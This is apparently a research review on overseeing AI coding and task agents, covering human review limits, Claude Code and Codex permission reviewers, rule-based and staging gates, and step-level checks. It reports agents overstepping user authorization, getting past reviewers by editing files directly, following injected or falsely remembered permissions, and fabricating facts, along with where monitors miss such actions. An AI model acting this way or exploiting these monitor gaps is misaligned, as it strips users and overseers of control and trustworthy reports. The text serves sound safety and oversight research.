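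Experts miss errors in their own field too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the medical information service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

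People also miss errors when they review work that AI didn't produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper. The main change with AI is the amount of work that people have to review.

### More work than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled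 the extra work by approving roughly twice as many without comment.

The share of changes that the company later reverted fell slightly, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The fall is weaker evidence about whether human review matters. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, so the tools may have caught problems that people no longer did, or the silent approvals may never have caught much. Developers also revert code only after someone notices a serious problem, and many defects take longer to appear or never lead to a revert.

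The company had unusually generous AI budgets, but reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, but less than 30% of those from contributors it calls "fleet operators".

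Some developers cope by relying on test results. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they treat these results as guarantees that the code is correct. Their approval then adds no information beyond the tests.

### Whether the AI's explanation helps

An explanation can speed up a review, but it can also lead the reviewer to accept a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw the model's explanation did best, with about 73% correct overall. They accepted 89% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

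A reader can check each step of an explanation of an LSAT answer against the question's text, but checking a factual claim requires outside evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several kinds of help from an AI assistant. Most kinds made people more accurate when the assistant was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no overall gain. The exception was showing people only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on claims the assistant judged correctly, and did not fall on claims it got wrong (64%, compared with 61.5% without this help).

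*Show me the evidence* (2026) found that quoting relevant passages and explaining how they supported the verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice than giving no explanation did. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that general summaries misled readers. The paper warns that selective quotation could still be very persuasive.

### What a person adds

People know what the work is for, and sometimes they only find out what they want when they see the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that users changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, and they expect human review to stay necessary for that reason even as models improve. For example, the owner may realize on reading the report that she cares more about delivery times than price, which no verifier could have checked for because she had not yet thought of it.

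People may also notice different errors than agents do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments with human-agent teams at an X-ray facility, in which 8% to 18% of all corrections came from the person catching errors made by others. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. A person can also look beyond the record. For example, if the owner sees a new account number for Alder, she can phone Alder.

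A reviewer model usually decides whether an action fits the task, but the owner can also rule out a kind of action altogether, such as letting any agent make payments for her. Of the practitioners that Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it administrator rights. The owner only has to make such a decision once, and if the software enforces it, it holds even when she is tired.

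Finally, a person can answer for the result, which matters to customers and courts. But Dissanayake and colleagues argue that final approval is not enough for meaningful responsibility, because someone may be formally accountable for work they never understood well enough to judge.

### When human review has worked

In a randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists oversaw assessments by AMIE, a medical AI system, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. Doctor and system together made fewer errors overall, and according to the paper, the doctors identified most of the fabrications. But because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any fabrications they missed.

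*For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in the consultation can compare the note with their own memory of it. Omissions were still hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, far longer than people usually spend on a permission prompt.

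The physicians who missed errors in patient messages were experts too, so expertise alone isn't enough. Their patients were fictitious, and stakes seem to affect how carefully people look. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents said they watch an agent more closely when the task is important or risky. Time also matters. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the extra time probably went into repairing the code. The studies differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most, but people did best when they had few cases, real consequences, access to the evidence and several minutes to study it.

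Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. The owner's payments could meet the same conditions. If her software asked her only about transfers to accounts she had never paid before, she might see one request a month. The software could show the new account number beside the one from Alder's last invoice, include the document where the agent found the new number, and hold the payment until she had time to call.

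## Checks before an action takes effect

Some action gates leave the decision to a person. For example, a payment tool might hold every transfer to an unfamiliar account until the owner has phoned the supplier. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave most such decisions to a reviewer model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how their gates work and how often the gates make mistakes.

### Which actions auto mode reviews

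In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the reviewer model. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software first applies the user's rules, which may allow an action, forbid it or require the software to ask the user. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for a few sensitive files such as Claude's own settings. The reviewer judges the rest, mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

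Some users had written rules that let the agent run any Python script, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This helps it resist injected instructions and keeps the agent from talking it into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. When Anthropic let the reviewer see everything, it did worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user allowed. A reviewer that saw only the actions missed the fewest of these, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

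The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions. The reviewer must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

### A quick filter and a slower review

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and blocks uncertain cases. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and misses on 52 real overeager actions.

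| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review checks only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release those but can't catch any the filter missed. It released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had flagged.

By the acceptance formula, an approval from the filter alone would multiply the odds that an action is harmless by about 14, while an approval from the full system multiplies them by about 6. But the full system wrongly blocks only about one in 200 harmless actions on average, and the filter alone would block about 17. Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and they would probably switch them off again if auto mode kept interrupting them.

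The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Recognizing danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the branch's history on the server. The reviewer would identify this as destructive but treat the user's remark as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

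The text of a command often shows that it is dangerous, but whether the user consented to it depends on what they meant by a few words. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed its benefits.

Anthropic has since stopped relying on the reviewer to judge consent in some cases. The reviewer should now never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks, and the user has to leave auto mode to send them. The software also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and tells the reviewer whether there is any.

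### Delegated work and blocked actions

When an agent passes part of its task to a subagent, the subagent receives the agent's instructions as if they came from the user. A reviewer that watched only the subagent would treat them all as authorized, including any the user never asked for. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, when the reviewer can still compare it with the user's own words.

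It also reviews the subagent's actions one by one, and then all together when the subagent finishes, in case planted text has turned the subagent against the user. If this final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. This makes false alarms much less disruptive. If each one ended the run, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of being stopped for no reason, even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. It originally ended the run if no user was available, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

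### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can normally read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands, but can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. A separate agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside it.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The snapshot does not measure how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

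In separate tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, missing the other 9.7%. That miss rate can't be compared with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI generated its test cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

Where the boundary is set matters as much as the reviewer. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file in a folder it may edit, the deletion is never sent for review. But a boundary that is too tight sends the reviewer many harmless requests. In that case, OpenAI recommends allowing specific additional folders or commands, and warns against broad permissions such as allowing all Python commands.

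After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, interrupt Codex's current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

### Requests that leave the limits open

Independent tests show how much both gates depend on a clear request. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed, including 70% of those its reviewer judged.

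The difference comes from edits to project files, which skip the reviewer and made up 37% of actions that changed something. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files directly, with the same effect. Ji and colleagues say their figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a different kind of work.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same 128 tasks. The reviewer in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), the one in Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%), and the one in Qwen Code, another coding agent, missed 28 of 35 (80%). The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. By the acceptance formula, an approval multiplied the odds that an action was permitted by between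 0.87 and 1.17, so it was practically worthless as evidence.

However, the reviewers could hardly have done much better. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger of giving vague instructions to an agent with a gate than of the quality of the reviewers' judgement.

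Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated which objects the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, this had a large effect:

| Reviewer | Misses: original request | Misses: limits stated | False alarms: original request | False alarms: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

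(The rates for the original requests differ slightly from those above because the reviewers judged the actions a second time.)

The sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action, and Claude Code's share of correct final results rose from 25% to 94%. But the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a real user may forget a limit or get it wrong.

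Clear limits also made it more important to show the reviewer tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, which doesn't reveal whose job it is. In a common test procedure with several models, reviewers that were given the limits but no tool results missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they were also given tool results. Auto mode withholds tool results from its reviewer to protect against injected instructions, which makes such violations harder to catch.

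Codex's remaining mistakes were almost the opposite of the ones Anthropic found. Its reviewer rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how much harm the action could do. In one test where the limits were stated, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the harm would be small or reversible.

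Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to answer whenever an action reached the slower review. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so false alarms on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that many blocked actions resulted from failed reviews. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors but also led to actions with valid permission being rejected. A team that measures only how many bad actions are blocked might therefore think a failing reviewer works well.

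### What fixed rules can express and guarantee

If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" in conversation, auto mode's reviewer treats this as a reason to block pushes. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the instruction may get lost. Anthropic tells users who want a "hard guarantee" to write a deny rule, which the software enforces in every mode.

Gates built from fixed rules can express less than a reviewer model, but what they do express holds every time:

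| Gate | What it can express | What it guarantees if every action passes through it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Which files and networks the agent can reach | The agent changes nothing outside |
| Permission rule | Which tools, commands or recipients the agent may use | The agent never uses a forbidden one, though another may have the same effect |
| Spending limit | How much money the agent may spend | The total stays within the limit, whatever the agent buys |
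| Reversible staging | Which changes to keep, once their effects are known | Rejected changes disappear, if they affected only the copy |
| Reviewer model | Almost anything a user can put into words | Nothing, though a team can measure its error rates |

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how many of the rules that developers want are simple enough for software to enforce. It compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit. Software can enforce "never run npm publish", a command that releases a package to the public, but "never put customer secrets in logs" requires someone to judge what counts as a secret. Developers could enforce some of the other rules by writing extra code, so the low figure partly reflects the limits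 of Claude Code's built-in controls.

Rules can be more detailed than a list of forbidden commands. *LEANGUARD*, a system described by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, uses policies written in Lean, the language from the section on proof checkers. It allows an action if and only if

(at least one permission covers it) and (it meets every requirement that applies) and (no prohibition applies) and (no part of the check failed to run)

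Requirements can refer to earlier events. For example, a shop's agent may exchange an item only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange and the agent has not already used that confirmation. The researchers proved that the program's decisions always match the policy's formal meaning.

They tested the gate on customer-service tasks with five fairly small models. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbade. With it, they carried out none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another benchmark, the researchers allowed the agents only to read data. This stopped most attacks, but the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required them to change something.

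The proof doesn't show that the policy contains the right rules, or that the facts supplied to the program are true. In the customer-service experiment, the proved gate still relied on a model to decide whether the customer had confirmed an action, and the model sometimes got this wrong.

A rule-based check can also show the agent exactly what is missing. When agents learned only that the gate had denied an action, they later met the requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 cases (5%). When they also learned which rule they had broken and received a hint, they did so in 48 of 526 (9%). That is still a low rate, but many of the denied actions would have been unacceptable after any correction. Claude Code now usually gives its agent only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier".

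### Trying the action first

Reversible staging lets a gate check an action's effects instead of only the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can recreate. In another, someone has changed the build instructions so that the same command deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish the two cases.

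The Caper system takes a snapshot of the working environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A reviewer model receives a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

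The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When Caper replaced the reviewer in auto mode, with the same model making the decisions, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In the researchers' own agent program, a reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it. The researchers had designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. On a more varied benchmark, using Caper in Claude Code lowered harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

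Staging works only for effects that stay in the copy. Caper can run a clean-up command and undo it, but the owner's bank can't make a trial transfer to a fraudster and take it back. A program can also behave differently the next time it runs, or detect that it is in a test environment and delay some of its actions until later.

### Permitted actions that rest on a false belief

Suppose the owner adds a sentence to her brief: "Order 500 boxes from whichever of the three is cheapest, and spend no more than €3,000." The sentence states the limits clearly, as Yang and colleagues recommend. The agent has read Cedar's price list from last year, believes Cedar is cheapest, and prepares an order for €2,600.

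Every gate would probably let this order through. Cedar is one of the three suppliers, and the amount is below the limit. The order size matches the owner's request, so a reviewer model should pass it. A trial run would show the 500 boxes she wanted. The order is wrong only because Alder is now cheaper, and none of these gates compares prices. Making them stricter would not help unless they stopped the agent from ordering at all.

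*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the same limit for simple checks that a program can run before an action, such as whether a file exists or a request has the right format. These checks can show that an action is valid and unambiguous, but not that it is the right one.

The owner could add a rule that the agent must open each supplier's newest price list before ordering. A gate like LEANGUARD could enforce the rule, and this would prevent the mistake about Cedar. But she would have to think of the rule beforehand, and it wouldn't catch the mistake about Birch, because the agent did open Birch's current price list and read it correctly except for the words "per bundle of twelve".

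The false belief may also be about the permission itself. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), agents relied on a memory of what their users had authorized in earlier conversations. When this memory wrongly included a permission, the agents took an unauthorized action in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the agents did so in one of 390. If the owner had allowed orders of up to €5,000 in spring and later withdrawn that permission, a gate that relied on the agent's outdated memory would approve such an order. To prevent this, the gate needs its own record of what she has allowed.

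An agent can cause harm without taking any action that a gate could stop. LEANGUARD checks only tool calls. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it. The owner's report is also just text, and if it recommends Cedar, she may take the most expensive step herself by signing a contract for next year.

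## Checks on plans, facts and intermediate results

If a step check had caught the outdated price in the table, the agent could have corrected it and continued from there, and would not have prepared the order from Cedar. A final check can also lead to a repair, but by then the agent may have to redo most of its work.

### Repairing a step or rejecting the run

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If any mistake ruins the result, the chance of a clean run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A final check that catches 90% of the bad runs and never rejects a good one accepts 43% of all runs. Of the accepted runs, 85% are correct, but the user has to discard more than half of all runs.

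Now suppose that a check after every step catches 90% of the mistakes, and the agent fixes those before continuing. Mistakes then remain in only 0.1% of steps, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the runs are correct. These results are only slightly more reliable than those the final check accepted, but the user gets about 90 correct results from 100 runs instead of 37.

| Steps in the task | Clean runs without a check | Runs the final check accepts | Accepted runs that are correct | Correct runs with step checks |
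|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% | 85% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 11% | 6% | 61% |

For a short task, a final check does nearly as well as checking intermediate results. Over 500 steps, almost every run contains a mistake, so most of the runs the final check accepts contain mistakes it missed.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step, and fatal unless repaired. In real runs, mistakes cluster, and agents recover from many of them without help. The more important assumptions are that step checks never raise false alarms and that every repair works. Suppose the step check also flags 5% of correct steps, and one in five of these false alarms leads the agent to replace a correct step with a wrong one. The check then adds about as many mistakes as the agent originally made, and only 33% of the runs are correct, fewer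 than with no check.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), based on lectures he gave in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in computer hardware: how a machine could compute reliably when its parts fail at random. His design carries each signal on a bundle of wires and restores the signal at every stage so that errors don't build up. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) explains that a small circuit called a restoring organ might reduce the share of wrong wires in a bundle from just under 5% to less than 2%.

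The method works only if the parts fail rarely enough, according to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026). In that paper's version, extra copies of each part add no protection against systematic errors.

An early form of step checking for language models checked written reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues studied feedback on the individual steps of a solution as well as on its final answer. Lightman and colleagues followed with *Let's verify step by step* (2023). This approach, called process supervision, trains models to predict whether each step is correct. Developers commonly use these models to guide the search for a solution or to rank candidates, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues note in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). A wrong step in written reasoning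 can be discarded without harm because it is only text, but an agent's wrong step may have already changed a file or sent a payment.

### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that checks every step by voting. MAKER solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

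MAKER calls a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeats the call until the model has returned one answer three more times than any other, then passes that answer to the next step. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

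1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

where k is the required lead. With a 1% error rate, a lead of two raises the chance of a clean 100-step run from 37% to 99%. For the 20-disk puzzle, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance, but a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a very long task needs only a few more votes per step. (MAKER managed with a lead of three because its model made fewer errors than this.)

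The formula assumes that votes go wrong independently. In a test on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both of two attempts. But in the full puzzle, when the researchers counted every answer, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

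The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, each move has one correct answer that a program can match exactly, and a short list of positions contains all the information needed for the next step. Voting also works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. If most attempts misread Alder's discount as applying to the whole order, more votes will make the wrong total look more certain.

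### Acceptance criteria for each subtask

A subtask with no single correct answer needs criteria for an acceptable result. In the system that Sung and colleagues used for the duck-egg problem, people write these criteria for each type of agent. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model that plans the task writes them.

The VeriMAP system divides a task into subtasks and writes the checks for each one before any agent starts work. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are written instructions for a reviewer model. An agent's result must pass every check before the next subtask can use it. If it fails, the agent is given the reason and tries again, up to three times by default. If those attempts also fail, the planner writes a new plan.

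In one example, an agent had to find values of x that never satisfy a certain equation, whatever the value of another number, a. It answered 2 and −2 because both made a denominator zero in an earlier rearrangement. A general reviewer accepted the answer for the same reason. VeriMAP's program substituted both values into the original equation, found that −2 always satisfies it, and sent the answer back for correction.

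The table shows accuracy with GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o mini doing the subtasks. The comparison system in the third column also divides the task, but its reviewer has only the subtask's instructions to check against.

| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Subtasks with a general reviewer | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about several news articles) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
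| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The specific criteria helped most on the hardest tasks, where VeriMAP beat the general reviewer by about 12 points. Its advantage over a single strong agent was small on most benchmarks and depended on replanning. When the researchers allowed only one plan, VeriMAP did worse than the single agent on three of the five benchmarks. Results also varied with the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 47.7% on the competition problems, compared with 34.2% for the single agent. On MultiHopRAG, it scored only 64.6%, compared with 84.4% for the single agent.

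The checks were unreliable. On the competition problems, VeriMAP accepted a wrong result in 55.4% of cases. If this is a share of all tasks, as it appears to be, it accepted about 94% of the wrong answers. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the general reviewer accepted wrong results in 71.6% of cases and VeriMAP in 23.0%, but VeriMAP also rejected correct work in 21.6% of cases, which the general reviewer never did.

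Before the agent opens any document, a planner could require the owner's table to list prices per single box, but only if the planner accounted for prices quoted per bundle.

### A check for each level of the plan

Results can each be correct and still not fit together. Afoud and Wu's *VReAct* design therefore checks each level of a task separately. The first check compares a single result with the step it was meant to complete, the second tests whether the results fit the plan, and the third compares the final answer with the request. Each check begins with fixed rules that take almost no compute, and a reviewer model judges only what passes them. A rejection shows which level is at fault, so the agent repeats only that part. If the agent runs out of attempts, it stops and reports which check it could not pass.

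Their pilot used five difficult questions and a small model with 8 billion parameters. Without checks, the agent answered none in ten attempts. With the fixed rules, it answered in eight of ten attempts and declined in the other two. The second pass exactly repeated the first, so the result amounts to four questions out of five. Of the nine corrections observed across all versions, eight came from the fixed rules and one from a reviewer model.

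The pilot can't show how much the checks contributed, because the versions with checks also had safeguards against endless loops. One safeguard stopped the agent from repeating the same action, which may have been enough to prevent the collapse seen in the versions without checks.

Adding a plan lowered the success rate. Runs that carried out a plan succeeded once in 12, and runs without one succeeded 12 times in 15. The researchers had not built the middle check, which compares results with the plan, and one failure shows why it matters. The question asked about a navigator who had explored the east coast of the continent where a certain man was born. The agent correctly found the birthplace, Guadalajara, but the next step returned the wrong navigator. The step after that was supposed to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result. Although that result was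 a person, the agent returned James Cook. Every answer passed its own check because it had the right form and appeared in a source. A simple rule comparing the kind of result expected with the kind received would have caught the mismatch.

Having a model review the plans did not solve the problem here. It rejected all five plans it was given, usually because they did not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do.

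### Checking sources and looking again

An agent can also check facts before it stores or uses them. One rule is to reject any fact without a source. Another is to recheck the environment before acting on a belief about it. For example, before relying on a price list that was the newest one an hour ago, the agent can list the folder to check for a newer one.

The two rules catch different errors in the owner's task. If the agent invented a price for Cedar, the first rule would reject it. The price from last year's list would pass that rule, because it has a real source, but a second look at the folder would reveal the current list.

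Wang and colleagues estimated how often such controls would have helped in the 95 failed runs they studied. For each run, Claude listed every control that would have detected the original error and been able to act on it, and named the most direct one.

| Control | Failures it would have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% | 11 |
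| Task contract that fixes the goal and its limits at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for recognizing a stalled run and stopping it | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |
| Restoring a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) | 1% | 0 |

Source checks came first, as the most direct control, because a quarter of the errors were fabrications. Agents stated facts they had never looked up, or passed a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" to a tool, which then reported success.

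The 1% for checkpoints seems to contradict the finding that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the runs. The likely explanation is that a checkpoint can undo an error only after something else has detected it and chosen which state to restore.

Like the figure of 35, all the figures in the table are judgements based on the logs, not results from testing the controls, so nobody knows how many of the failures the controls would have prevented. The 74% for an independent judge is probably the most optimistic, because to reach it the judge would have to recognize the decisive evidence without yet knowing how the run turned out.

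### Recognizing a failure while it happens

Zhao and colleagues tested a judge in this position. They took 600 recorded terminal runs, half of which had failed, cut each one off at several points, and gave the part before each cut to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had to decide whether the run had already passed lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered.

Given only the task's name, the model identified 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in. Given the main requirements as well, it identified 28.8%. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but the median warning came only at lock-in. Depending on the version, the model flagged just 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point.

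Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising recall for those errors from 3% to 22%. This supports fixing the criteria in advance, since even a strong model can't detect that a run has gone wrong without them. Still, the monitor could only read the record. In the run where the agent built a website in the wrong folder, a program that printed the folder's name would have revealed the error without any prediction.

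An early warning also doesn't mean the run should stop. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from an error, so a rule that ended every run at its first error would have lost about 430 of them.

### Feedback that makes the work worse

Even when an agent is free to decide what to do about a possible error, a false alarm may lead it to "repair" something that was right. Kumar and colleagues measured this on 1,080 responses to instructions with precise requirements, such as a maximum length or a particular keyword. A program counted how many requirements each response met before and after the model revised it.

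| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Original responses, not revised | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of the requirements not met | 90% |

With feedback from the judge that saw only the response, the model broke 331 requirements that it had previously met, compared with 56 without the feedback. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of changes elsewhere. The model fixed about as many failed requirements with the feedback (90) as without it (98). In a smaller experiment with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

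Few teams would hide the whole task from a reviewer, but they can easily leave out requirements stored elsewhere. When the judge saw the user's request without the precise requirements, its feedback still lowered the share by eight points.

On arithmetic problems, telling the model to revise without giving it any other feedback did the most harm. The model changed 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the problem lowered accuracy by about four points, which may be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction and check its response against it, but has nothing new to consult when it rechecks a finished calculation. Of the kinds of feedback in the main arithmetic experiment, only the answer key improved the results.

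### Accurate predictions that do not help

Even a good predictor of failure can lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict, during a run, whether the agent would fail. About 94% of the time, it would rate an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the run would probably fail.

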